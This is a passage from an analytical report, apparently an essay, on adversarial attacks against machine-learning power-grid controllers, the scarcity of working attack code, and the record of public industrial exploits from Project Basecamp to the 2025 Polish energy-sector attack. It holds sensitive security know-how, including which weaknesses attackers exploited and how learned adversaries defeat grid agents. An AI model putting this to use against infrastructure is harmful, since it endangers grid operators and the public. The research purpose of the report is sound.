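The largest gain came from using the attack to improve the agent. The ideal defence would be an agent that does well against the worst adversary for it:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\theta'} J(\theta,\theta')$$

Solving this means training the agent and adversary in turn, which earlier research had found slow and not clearly better. Pan and colleagues simplified this by fixing one trained adversary and adjusting only θ. They trained the KAIST agent for 100 rounds without attacks and another 100 under attack, and repeated this with each of the three attackers.

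| Trained against | No attack | Random line | Random, favouring loaded lines | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned attack | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned attack raised the agent's survival time under that attack from 46 steps to 333, or from about four hours to 28. The agent also improved when nobody was attacking, completing all ten test scenarios without a blackout and raising its average reward from 41.2 to 56.3. Extra training time alone probably doesn't explain the higher reward, because the agent trained against random cuts reached only 42.2.

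Training against random cuts protected the agent somewhat against random cuts but not against the learned attack, where survival fell from 46 steps to 24. An operator that trained its agent against the simplest available opponent could therefore be slightly worse off against a capable one, even though its own tests showed an improvement. This result is the study's best argument for giving operators strong attack code.

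Even the hardened agent had a blackout, on average, well before the three days were over. A determined attacker would also train a new adversary against the hardened agent, but Pan and colleagues left that case for future work.

They hardened only the KAIST agent because, they write, the others either had no available training code or did not perform comparably. Attacking an agent requires only a working copy, but retraining it requires its training code, so missing code held back the defence more than the attack.

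### Why a weak attack is a poor substitute

In later work, too, weak attacks make an agent look safe. The opponent that comes with Grid2Op is weak. According to *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the opponent cuts a random line from a fixed list, waits a set period before attacking again, and restores the line automatically.

Researchers still use this kind of opponent for training. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), agents trained with an opponent earned less reward during training, but their results varied less between runs. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness. Similar results across five training runs are weak evidence of robustness, because the agents could all still perform badly against an attack they had never met. *Optimizing Power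 Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey with its own experiments, found that agents still struggle in the current adversarial settings and that a significant gap remains between the test cases and real grids.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a public agent on the 14-bus grid against three attackers of different strength. All three falsify the agent's input data without touching the power lines. The first adds random errors to the measurements. The second uses a standard gradient method at every step and can alter each reading by up to 10%, which the researchers take to be the largest change that could pass a state estimator undetected. The third learns when to attack and which kind of false data to use.

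In most cases the random errors and the gradient attack left total reward and survival time above 90% of normal. The gradient attack changed fewer than two of the agent's decisions per 1,000 steps. The learned attack changed 53 per 1,000 and cut total reward, survival time and reward per action to below 30% of normal. A tester who had only the standard method would have passed this agent.

But the learned attacker also had the advantage of being able to replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, changes that an operator's bad-data check might well catch. Tjhay and colleagues do not separate the effect of these crude changes from that of good timing, so the result may overstate what a stealthy attacker could do.

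Packaged tools can have the same shortcoming. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox on an agent that charges and discharges a building's battery. Without an attack, the building used 88% as much electricity as it would have without the agent. Two attacks from the toolbox changed about 99% of the agent's decisions, but consumption rose only to 91% and 93%, because most new decisions were close to the old ones. A targeted attack raised consumption to 327%, but with distortions that anyone would notice, such as temperatures wrong by several degrees.

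Broda-Milian and colleagues then devised an attack that tries to reverse the agent's choice between charging and discharging. Against an agent with a continuous range of actions, it raised consumption to 124%, while a direct attack under the same limit on changes reached 102%. They had to write some of the code themselves, because most published attacks target models that choose between categories and do not fit a controller that outputs a continuous number. The toolbox let them start quickly, but its ready-made attacks understated how badly a controller could fail. The same attack had much less effect on an agent restricted to 20 discrete actions, which suggests a simple defence.

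Another weakness of a fixed public attack as a test is that people can tune a system to it. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) describe their entry to this year's AI4RealNet challenge, a successor to the earlier competitions. Their controller completed 189 of the 208 week-long scenarios in the final test, on a grid with 118 buses and 186 lines. It chooses actions by optimisation and short simulations, without a learned decision rule. They tried learned components at three points in the design and detected no improvement.

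The challenge's opponent attacks 22 lines in three regions. It cancels an attack on a region if any of that region's attackable lines is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues noticed this rule, and their controller deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region. They measured the effect on 764 scenarios of their own:

| Controller | Scenarios completed, of 764 | Attacks that took place |
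|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Same, without disconnecting lines in advance | 679 | 2,378 |
| Does nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 |

The trick removed 97% of the attacks but accounts for only 27 of the 706 completed scenarios, so the controller performs well without it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say that the attack counts measure exposure, not how well the controller withstands an attack. An attacker free to choose another line could exploit the controller's loss of spare capacity. In the last row, reconnecting lines appears to be worse than doing nothing, partly because each reconnection opens a region to attack again, which shows how misleading a fixed test can be.

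The challenge is also easier than the test in Pan and colleagues' study. Its opponent attacks each region about once every 32 hours and picks the most heavily loaded line four times as often as the least loaded one. The 2026 result therefore doesn't show that the weakness found in 2021 is gone. Krame Kadurha and colleagues name adversaries with their own objectives, information and resources as the natural next step. The challenge still has no learned adversary, five years after Pan and colleagues built one. The lack of released code may be part of the reason, although a capable team could have written its own.

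### What happens when the code is missing

Pan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they would make their code public. In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (2024), Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer reviewed 34 papers on attacks against machine learning in power grids and marked Pan's as having no source code. Pan's paper does list the adversary's training settings, and the training ran on a single graphics card, so rebuilding the code would take skill and time more than money.

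Six of the 34 papers (about 18%) supplied source code, compared with 39% in an earlier study of machine-learning papers at leading security conferences. Sánchez and colleagues describe a "noticeable resistance to distributing experimental code" but do not establish its cause. The gap does not prove that grid researchers withhold code out of caution, because leading security conferences may press authors harder for code than energy journals do.

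The code released with a paper also does not always include the attack. Of the six papers that released code, only four included it. About a dozen others gave the attack as pseudo-code, and the rest described it, so for roughly half of these published attacks a tester would start from prose and equations.

Sánchez and colleagues tried to run what they had, and found these faults:

| Subject of the paper | What went wrong |
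|---|---|
| Load forecasting | A data file was missing, so they could not check the results |
| Forecasting from several time series | Modules were missing, file names did not match, and nothing explained the order of execution |
| State estimation | The target model ran only after several changes, and gave slightly different results |
| Power-quality recognition | Files were missing and a software library failed to load |
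| Energy pricing | The download of the data failed |

The first row covers the attack on temperature data by Chen and colleagues, who offered their code as a package for testing load forecasters. The missing file matters less to an operator than to other researchers, because an operator would use its own load records. But without the file, the operator can't first reproduce the published result, which is the usual way to check whether an attack is working properly. A missing module is a bigger problem, because someone has to guess what it did.

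One of the six releases ran as supplied. The reviewers don't name it, but they report faults in the other five, which leaves the code for a 2023 paper on evading intrusion detection by Mumrez, Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer. All three reviewers co-wrote that paper, so although its code was available on request, they were in effect requesting their own code. No code from an independent group ran without repairs. Results are little better at leading security conferences, where 82% of papers with code also needed extra packages, changed paths or corrections.

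One other paper, on forecasting solar power, had promised its material on request, but its corresponding author was unable to supply the data. Two requests, one of them within the same group, are far too few to estimate a success rate, but an operator should not count on such a promise.

According to Sánchez and colleagues, having the code that did run made further experiments possible. They changed every pair of the six traffic features that the intrusion detector used, by the same amount each time. The most damaging pair was the one that a standard method for explaining models had ranked as most important. This suggests an easy way for a defender to find the features that most need protection, or that the detector should do without. Like the original study, theirs changed only the feature values, not real network traffic.

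Without released code, a tester has to rebuild the attack, and if the rebuilt attack fails, the tester cannot be sure that the model is robust. The team that tested stickers on road signs did rebuild an attack, but few grid operators would do so for one test. They would more likely use attacks that already have working code, which in practice are the weaker standard ones.

### Releasing the experiment, or only the laboratory

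Some research groups have released more. In *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues (2022) studied whether hijacked solar plants could disturb the voltage on a simulated medium-voltage grid. Solar plants connect through inverters, which can also help hold the voltage steady. Earlier researchers had shown mathematically that a few hijacked inverters could make the uncompromised ones overreact, amplifying the disturbance.

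Veith and colleagues made the known attack more realistic in three stages, changing one thing at a time. They first reproduced it on a grid with no other activity. Then they added real weather data and ordinary consumers, which made the attack stronger in the July simulation, with voltages above 1.25 times normal. Finally, they replaced the fixed attack with a learning agent that saw only the voltages at its own plants. The agent found the same kind of attack without any hint and adapted it to how quickly the inverters not taking part in the attack respond.

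Veith and colleagues use machine learning only for the attacker, and the target is a conventional control rule. Their code can therefore test a grid's voltage control, but it cannot test for weaknesses in a trained model. It is still a rare example of a full release, because they published the relevant code with the experiment definitions needed to repeat every run. Many of the releases in the 34-paper review lacked those definitions.

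They also rate the threat to real power systems as low and explain why. They made the solar plants unusually large so that the effect would show within a short simulation. Their grid has no inertia and no rules on how fast a plant may change the voltage, and a real operator would disconnect the attacker after the first oscillation. These differences from a real grid make the code safe to publish, but they also make it less informative for operators.

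By contrast, Bader, Sen and colleagues released WATTSON, the open-source environment used in *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids*, which joins a simulated grid to an emulated communication network. They compared it with a small physical grid in a laboratory, and its behaviour matched except for brief dips of about 4 kW. It can handle a realistic distribution grid with 475 electrical components and 239 network devices. The team also published recordings of the network traffic and the state of the grid during its attacks.

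Bader and colleagues withheld the attack code itself, citing ethics and risk. They say that they discussed the attacks with experts from a national cybersecurity agency and several grid operators, and that withholding the code agrees with the experts' judgement. The attacks target communications, not learned models. One is a reconstruction of Industroyer, the malware that cut power to a fifth of Kyiv in 2016. In the simulation, this reconstruction disconnected more than 1.6 MW of load.

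The environment and the recordings are enough for some tests. A detector only monitors traffic, so an operator or vendor can run it on the recordings and count the attacks it misses. A defence that intervenes is harder to test, because recorded traffic doesn't change in response. Bader and colleagues had the code, so they could rerun the Industroyer attack after configuring the substation devices to accept commands only from the control centre, and the attack failed. Outsiders who want to test another defence against it must write the attack first. Adversarial training also requires a working attack.

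### Whether any operator has used released attack code

No grid operator appears to have published a test in which it used someone else's released attack code on a model it relies on. The nearest case is RTE's test of competition agents, but its engineers wrote the opponent themselves and the agents were not running a grid. RTE also developed the framework used to organise the competitions, according to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (Artelys, 2024). Artelys, a software company, entered the best-performing agent in 2023 and also describes a decision-support tool that plans the grid's layout a day ahead for operators. People close to control rooms therefore know this research well, even if they have not used it to test a working system.

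The lack of published tests by operators is only weak evidence that no such tests happen, because an operator has little reason to publish the weaknesses of its own systems. Such tests are probably rare, though, because switching agents still run in simulators, most of the available research code needs repair, and few operators have the staff to repair it. Researchers have measured the benefit to operators in simulation, but nobody has yet shown it in a control room.

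The only operators with a recorded opinion on releasing attack code are those whom Bader and colleagues consulted, and they supported withholding it. They were judging tools that open circuit breakers and falsify measurements on equipment already in service. Nobody seems to have asked them about releasing an adversary that works only on a simulated grid, which is much less dangerous.

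## What attackers have done with public attack code

Researchers have published exploits for industrial equipment since at least 2008, so there is now some record of who has used them. These exploits attack ordinary software and devices, not machine-learning models, but much of the equipment runs power grids. The people who released them also faced the same dispute over whether publishing attack code helps security testers more than attackers.

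### Project Basecamp

The best-known release came in January 2012. Digital Bond, a consulting firm run by Dale Peterson, sponsored six researchers, mostly volunteers, to test six widely used programmable logic controllers. These are rugged computers that read sensors and operate equipment such as pumps and breakers. The team presented its results at Digital Bond's conference in Miami Beach and released modules for Metasploit, a free collection of exploits for security testing. To run a module, a user needs only the target's address and a few settings. Rapid7, the company that manages Metasploit, reported more than a million downloads of it a year in *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices*.

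The first modules attacked the D20, a substation controller made by GE. In *Project Basecamp*, Peterson (2012) called the D20 an extreme example. GE was still selling it, although its operating system had reached end of life in 1999, its processor dated from 1987, and GE had said in 2010 that it would not address the product's security issues.

Peterson hoped to repeat the success of Firesheep, a browser plug-in that let anyone in a café take over a stranger's Facebook or Twitter session. Researchers had described the flaw more than two years earlier, and the websites had not fixed it. After Firesheep, so many users complained that the websites soon offered encrypted connections and, a few months later, made them the default. Peterson wanted utility executives to see how easily someone could take over their equipment, then demand and pay for secure replacements. He did not expect to shame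 controller vendors into acting, and he wrote that ten years of quieter efforts had brought "scant progress".

Reid Wightman, who wrote several of the modules, expected somebody to misuse them soon and said he was losing sleep over it. He still favoured release because he thought governments and capable attackers already knew about the flaws. He argued that unskilled attackers who got the tools in 2012 would do little harm because they would not understand the processes they were disrupting. If nothing changed for another five or ten years, attackers would have learned how to cause real harm, and the controllers would be just as easy to take over. Wightman was accepting some minor attacks on other people's equipment in the hope of preventing serious ones later, which could work only if vendors and owners responded.

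The team had not told the vendors or ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT questioned Peterson about this at the conference, according to Threatpost's *More from Basecamp*. Vendors accused the researchers of irresponsible disclosure, as Threatpost's *Project Basecamp Adds Stuxnet-type Attack Module to Metasploit* reported that April.

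Wightman replied that the vendors had already had years to fix the flaws. Schneider had known since 2006 about a hidden account in one of its controllers, and researchers had demonstrated serious flaws in Koyo's devices in 2009. The Department of Homeland Security asked the team to hold back its Koyo tool to give the company time, but the team released it in February 2012 along with several other tools.

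Peterson also answered that there was often nothing to disclose. Many controllers were "insecure by design", meaning that they carried out any command they received, whoever sent it. One of the February modules could stop controllers made by many manufacturers, because it used EtherNet/IP, an industrial protocol whose standard required no authentication for many commands. About 300 vendors belonged to the organisation responsible for that standard.

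This answer works for missing authentication, which no vendor could have fixed in a few weeks. It is weaker for the buffer overflow that the team also exploited in the D20, because vendors do patch ordinary programming errors of that kind. It also leaves out the owners, who could have used advance notice to disconnect controllers from the internet even without a patch.

After the code was released, ICS-CERT advised owners in *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* (2012) to keep controllers off the internet, behind firewalls and separate from business networks. It warned that the new modules could let less skilled users exploit the D20, and that controllers from four of the five affected vendors were widely used in the energy sector, particularly the electric grid. Attackers could find targets for the modules with free search engines for internet-connected devices, such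 as Shodan. ICS-CERT added that owners could use the same search engines to find their own exposed equipment.

### What vendors and owners changed

GE first responded publicly by asking customers to contact their support representative, according to ICS-CERT's *GE D20ME PLC Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2012). It later released a successor, the D20MX, which Peterson credited with sturdier software, some protection for firmware updates and a modern platform that GE could upgrade. But the D20MX still used grid protocols, including IEC-104, that do not check who is sending a command. Peterson also blamed owners, saying that only a very small percentage had chosen to deal with insecure controllers, too few to make vendors act.

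Four years after Basecamp, Peterson reported that several of the vendors whose devices the team had tested were introducing signed firmware, which lets a controller reject altered software, and that some were adding protocols that authenticate the sender. He acknowledged that people still disagreed about whether Basecamp had helped, done harm or made no difference.

In 2022 the security company Forescout looked for the same kind of weakness and found 56 cases in the products of ten manufacturers. About 70% of the devices it analysed had some kind of security certification. SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* reports that Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of security research, said not much had changed since Basecamp. His statement does not contradict Peterson's report, because new models can improve while old ones stay in production and in service. Forescout also had no comparable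 count from 2012, so the 56 cases can't show a trend.

It is also unclear whether Basecamp caused the improvements. Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed Siemens controllers running uranium centrifuges, had become public in 2010 and put pressure on the same industry.

The comparison with Firesheep was also too hopeful. A website can switch all its users to encryption at once, whereas the owner of a substation has to buy, install and test a new controller. Many owners did not want the change. *Project Basecamp: Tempest in a Teapot* (2012), a post on a control-system security blog, described more resistance to device authentication among end users than among vendors. A load forecaster is easier to replace than a substation controller, so released code might get models repaired faster, though the operator would still have to want the repair and pay for it.

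### How many attacks needed no specialist

Critics of releases like Basecamp fear that ready-made tools let unskilled people attack industrial equipment. *Attacking Operational Technology Without Specialized Knowledge* (Kempinski, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2024) examines how many past attacks such people could have carried out. Its "unspecialised attacker" chooses a target deliberately and can use common hacking tools such as Metasploit, but cannot write such tools or change them much. This attacker knows nothing about industrial equipment or the process it controls.

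The study started with 190 publicly reported attacks on operational technology between 1988 and 2022. It excluded 101 because no public source explained how the attacker had moved through the victim's network, and another 42 because they were untargeted worms or thefts of business information, or because too little was known about them. That left 47 attacks.

Kempinski and colleagues divided each attack into up to ten steps, from gaining access to interfering with the process, and classified the tools used at each. They accepted any method of gaining access, since an insider might have had access already. At every later step, the attacker had to use hacking tools that anyone can get, use ordinary software or physical access that took no specialist knowledge, or skip the step.

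Eighteen of the 47 attacks (38%) met these conditions, so an unspecialised attacker could have carried them out. Capable groups also use simple tools when those are enough, so they may have carried out some or all of these attacks.

The 18 attacks also include some that did not use public attack code. In 2007, for instance, a disgruntled system administrator deleted files that a manufacturer's servers needed to start, and production stopped for several days. Insiders carried out six of the 18. In other cases, the attacker found equipment on the open internet. GhostSec, a hacktivist group, reached several controllers through their web interfaces and stopped the programs they were running. Four of the 18 attacks hit water or wastewater systems, three hit transport and only one hit power and utilities.

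The 38% is also a poor estimate of how common such attacks are. Kempinski and colleagues used only public reports. The security firm Mandiant, which also studies simple attacks on industrial equipment, has found that most of its cases never became public. Kempinski and colleagues also excluded 58 ransomware attacks for lack of detail, and they think many of these would have qualified. If all 58 had, the share would be 76 of 105, or 72%.

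The exclusions may also have raised the figure. Attacks on internet-exposed controllers stayed in the sample because they involve no movement through a network, while complicated intrusions dropped out if the victim never published the details. Kempinski and colleagues also assumed that an attacker had made no effort to avoid detection unless a report mentioned it, which makes attacks look simpler. Their most cautious figure, 18 of 190 attacks (9.5%), counts every excluded attack as too difficult for an unspecialised attacker. They conclude that unspecialised attackers are a realistic threat, but that these data cannot show how common they are.

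### Where the public tools come from

Kempinski and colleagues also searched for tools such an attacker could get. In three public collections, including Metasploit, they found 228 exploits published between 2008 and 2022 for software or devices used only in operational technology. Of these, 91 target embedded devices, such as controllers.

| What the exploit does | For devices | Of these, using the protocol's own commands | For software |
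|---|---|---|---|
| Runs commands or code of the attacker's choice | 28 | 10 | 79 |
| Stops the system from working | 13 | 1 | 11 |
| Attacks through a web page that the victim opens | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Reveals sensitive information | 17 | 9 | 13 |
| Reads, creates, changes or deletes files | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Bypasses logins or permissions | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| **Total** | **91** | **21** | **137** |

Writing an exploit for a device usually requires specialist knowledge, but using one may not. The 21 exploits in the third column use commands that are part of the protocol, as Basecamp's EtherNet/IP module did. They come with working code, and the user only has to supply details of the target, such as its network address.

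Kempinski and colleagues could not test whether all 228 exploits work. Many fit only one version of one product, so the total overstates how much equipment an attacker could reach with them. SecurityWeek's *Public ICS Hacking Tools Make It Easier to Launch Attacks* reported a larger, earlier count from 2020, when Mandiant was tracking nearly 100 tools for attacking or exploring industrial systems, plus hundreds of exploit modules covering more than 500 vulnerabilities. Most of those modules belonged to two commercial testing products, which Kempinski and colleagues did not search.

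Mandiant could not match 71% of the vulnerabilities to a public record. The modules are therefore less useful for defence, because an owner would find it hard to tell whether one works against its own equipment. A researcher who releases an exploit can avoid this problem by stating exactly which flaw it uses and which products it affects.

Kempinski and colleagues found no notable tools for industrial equipment on three criminal markets, two in Russian and one in English, although sellers did offer access to industrial companies' networks and pirated copies of a commercial tool for testing ordinary IT networks. Researchers had originally published most of the 228 public exploits. On this evidence, an attacker who wants a ready-made industrial exploit is more likely to get it from researchers than from criminals. But three markets are a small sample, and they may lack such tools because criminals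 don't want them or because the free ones are good enough. Kempinski and colleagues do not conclude that researchers should keep such work secret.

### Public modules in the hands of activists

The clearest case of public code replacing specialist knowledge came in 2022, when SiegedSec, a hacktivist group, attacked internet-exposed industrial equipment in the United States to protest restrictions on abortion. *We (Did!) Start the Fire* (Kapellmann Zafra, Lunden and Brubaker, 2023), written for Mandiant, describes attacks by SiegedSec and GhostSec on equipment in the United States, Israel and Russia in June and July that year. The two groups used Metasploit modules for the industrial protocols IEC-104 and EtherNet/IP. Kempinski and colleagues think SiegedSec probably didn't know enough to do this without the modules. The groups also had a custom tool for Modbus, another industrial protocol,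 so at least one of them could write such a tool or get somebody else to.

One of the modules probably came from Basecamp. Rapid7's *Allen-Bradley/Rockwell Automation EtherNet/IP CIP Commands*, which describes Metasploit's public module for that protocol, traces the module to Digital Bond's original and lists Wightman as an author. The module can stop a controller or crash its network card. Kempinski and colleagues also write that the 2022 attackers used research tools published in 2012. The activists could still use a ten-year-old module because the protocol accepted unauthenticated commands and owners had left equipment reachable from the internet.

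Basecamp's critics were therefore right that somebody would misuse the tools. Wightman's prediction that such attacks would be feeble also fits this case. Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues report no confirmed damage from the modules. They could not fully verify most hacktivist claims that year and judged that the groups exaggerated more often than not. For instance, GhostSec claimed responsibility for an incident at a Russian hydroelectric plant, but Mandiant found nothing connecting the group to it. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, by the FBI, CISA and NSA, describes such groups' attacks as less sophisticated and lower in impact.

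### What capable groups used instead

Capable groups have shown little need for public exploits of industrial equipment. In April 2022, four US agencies warned of a custom toolkit built to find, take over and control Schneider and Omron controllers, as well as servers that use OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data. According to CISA's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* (2022), the attackers would first need access to the operational technology network. The alert reports no disruption caused by the toolkit.

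The toolkit's makers also packaged it for easier use, as modules with a console that imitates the target device's own interface. CISA warned that this lets less skilled operators do the work of more skilled ones. A capable group can therefore lower the skill an attack requires without help from researchers. The makers did use some public knowledge, however, since one tool exploited a known flaw in a motherboard driver. Dos Santos of Forescout told SecurityWeek that this toolkit and most other malware for industrial equipment relied on insecure design, the weakness Basecamp had publicised, rather than on programming errors.

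Attackers sometimes need no exploit for the equipment. In late 2022 Sandworm, a group linked to Russia, caused a power cut in Ukraine. It probably used tools already present in the victim's control system to open a substation's breakers, as Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) report in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*.

The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 depended mostly on poor configuration. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national response team, covers at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Each farm had a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet without a second form of identification. The attacker later wiped the firewalls, so CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attacker got in. Some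 of the firewalls had previously contained known flaws, and companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites.

Once inside, the attacker mostly used passwords that nobody had changed:

| Equipment at the farms | How the attacker got in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi remote terminal units, which link a farm to the grid company | Default account | Corrupted firmware made them restart endlessly |
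| Mikronika remote terminal units | Default password | Deleted files disabled them |
| Hitachi protection relays, in two cases | Default account, which the maker's recommended setup would have disabled | They shut down and would not restart |
| Moxa devices that connect serial equipment to the network | Default password | The attacker reset them and locked the owners out |
| Computers that display the substation's status | Default password set at installation | Malware destroyed their data; computers with a different password escaped |

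The farms lost contact with the grid companies but kept generating electricity. Even if all 30 had stopped, Poland's grid would have stayed stable, according to analyses that CERT Polska cites.

Some of the Hitachi units could check the signature on new firmware, the kind of improvement Peterson had welcomed after Basecamp. No owner had turned this feature on, and a known flaw would have let the attacker bypass it anyway.

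The attacker in Poland used public code, mainly against ordinary computers. Impacket, a free set of scripts for working with network protocols, helped the attacker explore the display computers at some farms and move between computers at the large heat and power plant. The programs that destroyed data were new. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of one of them, which the attacker used against a manufacturing company on the same day. That part was slower than overwriting whole files, but the attacker didn't need efficient code. Withholding code for programs this simple may no longer create much extra work for an attacker.

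CERT Polska announced on 8 August 2026, in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), that the attacker had also struck a smaller plant supplying heat to 50,000 people. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs the route. The attacker entered a wind farm through its firewall and reached a mobile router there, which gave access to a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with remote sites. The attacker found a controller on that network, located at the heat and power plant, whose administrator account still had the default password, and used the controller to enter the plant's own network.

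The attacker then spent a week exploring. On 29 December, plant staff found several Siemens controllers stopped and protected with a new password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators restored the controllers from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. CERT Polska does not identify the tool that stopped the controllers, so it could have been public. But the attacker needed patience and a badly configured network to get that far, and attempts to reach some of the plant's motor drives failed, possibly because the exploration was incomplete. Wightman had argued in 2012 that gathering information mattered at least as much as the exploit.

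None of this shows that public exploits are harmless. Attackers in Poland used default passwords because they worked. If owners changed these passwords and closed the exposed connections, attackers would have more use for exploits.

### No documented attack on a grid's models

No publicly documented attack on a power grid appears to have used an adversarial attack on a machine-learning model. The activists, the group behind the Ukrainian power cut and the attacker in Poland all targeted ordinary equipment and software. Kempinski and colleagues do not describe any attack on a model either.

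This is some evidence against the idea that such attacks are already common. It also fits the incentives, since an intruder who can stop a turbine with a default password has little reason to fool a forecast. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has tried. If a share *q* of attacks target a model, and investigators recognise and report such an attack with probability *d*, the chance that *N* independent attacks produce no documented case is

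$$(1-qd)^N$$

Kempinski and colleagues started with 190 attacks. If 1% of attacks target a model, and investigators recognise and report every one that does, there is about a 15% chance that a set of 190 would include no reported attack on a model. If investigators recognise and report only one in ten, the chance is about 83%. Many of the 190 victims probably had no model worth attacking, which would make both chances higher.

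Operators could well fail to recognize an attack on a machine-learning system. At the smaller Polish plant, a turbine had stopped, yet staff first blamed a contractor's engineers and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska then needed more than three months to work out what had happened. A manipulated load forecast might look like an ordinary bad forecast and leave no broken equipment behind.

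The lack of recorded cases is also weak evidence of what would happen if researchers released more code, because it doesn't show why attackers have ignored adversarial attacks. They may have had no use for them, or they may have lacked working code, which Sánchez and colleagues found was scarce.

Past misuse of exploits is only a partial guide to how attackers might use attack code for machine-learning systems. SiegedSec's modules worked on equipment that anyone could reach over the internet and that obeyed anyone's commands. An attack on a grid model also needs access to the model's inputs, so quick misuse by amateurs is less likely. Misuse can also come years after release. The activists probably used the EtherNet/IP module when it was about ten years old, and Chen and colleagues published their attack on load forecasters only in 2019.

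## How much time withholding code buys

If a researcher keeps attack code private, attackers have to wait until one of them writes it. The delay helps operators only if they use it to protect their systems, for example by installing a patch. Security companies have measured how quickly attackers exploit flaws and defenders fix them for thousands of flaws in ordinary software. Comparable records for attacks on machine-learning models don't seem to exist, so this section starts with the software figures.

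### Exploits published before and after the patch

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) compares flaws whose exploit code appeared before the patch with flaws whose code appeared afterwards. Kenna sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so a finding that public code is dangerous suits its business. Kenna commissioned the study and supplied much of the data, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, did the analysis.

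The data cover 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna's scans of 13 million devices at nearly 500 organisations showed when owners fixed the flaws, and the security company Fortinet and others supplied records of attacks. Exploit code was public for 6.5% of the flaws, sensors detected attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% had both. Sensors therefore detected attacks on about 20% of the flaws with public code and under 3% of the rest.

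For each group, the analysts plotted the share of recorded attack activity that had taken place by each date after the patch. When code came out before the patch, the curve ran an average of 98 days ahead of the other. The gap keeps widening, so the average depends on how long the analysts watched. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a short summary, wrongly describes it as exploitation starting 98 days earlier. A previous edition with less data put the gap at 47 days. The analysts also found that exploited flaws with public code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity as exploited flaws without it, spread across six times as many organisations.

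Owners did not fix flaws faster when attack code came out before the patch. They took 63 days on average, compared with 53 days when the code came out after the patch. This is poor evidence that early code slows repairs, because the analysts counted from the day the flaw was published, so the averages may include time some owners spent waiting for a patch. The analysts also did not measure whether public code pushed vendors to write patches sooner, a common argument for early release.

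The analysts write that they "ruled out all other hypotheses" for the earlier attacks, which goes too far. Cyentia's *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?* describes a rival explanation, that public code only makes attacks easier to see. Security products recognise many attacks by their signatures, and engineers often use exploit code to write those signatures, so releasing code early might reveal attacks that were already happening.

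The study answers this well for the 98-day gap. Signatures tended to arrive later when code preceded the patch, so faster signatures can't explain the earlier attacks. A further argument, that less than 0.2% of attack activity fell on the first day a signature was in use, is weaker than it sounds, because activity spread evenly over two years would put 0.14% on every day. The analysts also did not apply the signature test to the fifteenfold difference. Without public code to work from, engineers may write a poor signature or none, and sensors will then miss attacks.

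The other explanation is that people write exploits for flaws that attackers would have wanted anyway, and the analysts never tested this. When they looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, the ratio rose from 15 to nearly 30. Those flaws are more alike in kind, but some may be in products that millions of people use and others in products that hardly anybody uses. Some of the early code may also have been copied from attacks already under way. The study therefore shows that public code is a good warning of attacks, but it probably overstates how many attacks the code causes.

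### Attacks in the days around a release

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, looked more closely at the days around a release. They had four years of traffic from decoy computers, which by then were at about 50 sites in 30 countries. They ran Metasploit's exploit modules against a decoy in their laboratory, recorded the traffic each produced, and searched the four years of traffic for matches. Of about 150,000 groups of similar traffic, 19,000 matched. Many of these probably had nothing to do with Metasploit, so the researchers first kept only the 700 whose busiest day fell within five days of the matching module's release.

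Attacks in these 700 groups peaked one day after release and faded within another day or so. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected a slower rise and fall, because they thought the users would be amateurs who heard about a module gradually. They concluded that the users were well organised, watched for new modules and tried them at once on a large scale.

The filter guarantees a peak near the release date, but it doesn't explain the whole result. If the busiest days had fallen at random over the four years, only about 140 of the 19,000 groups would have landed in that 11-day window, spread evenly across it. The finding that attacks were short-lived is less reliable, because the filter excluded any module that attackers used most heavily months later. The Kenna study, which counted all recorded activity, found that exploitation spread gradually over two years. The activists who probably used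 a Basecamp module ten years after its release also fit that slower pattern.

Some attacks in the Eurecom data began a day or two before the official release. Those attackers already had an exploit, so withholding the module would not have stopped them. The counts are small and the decoys were simple imitations of real computers, but the study shows that nearly twenty years ago some attackers were ready to use new code within a day.

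### What a delay is worth

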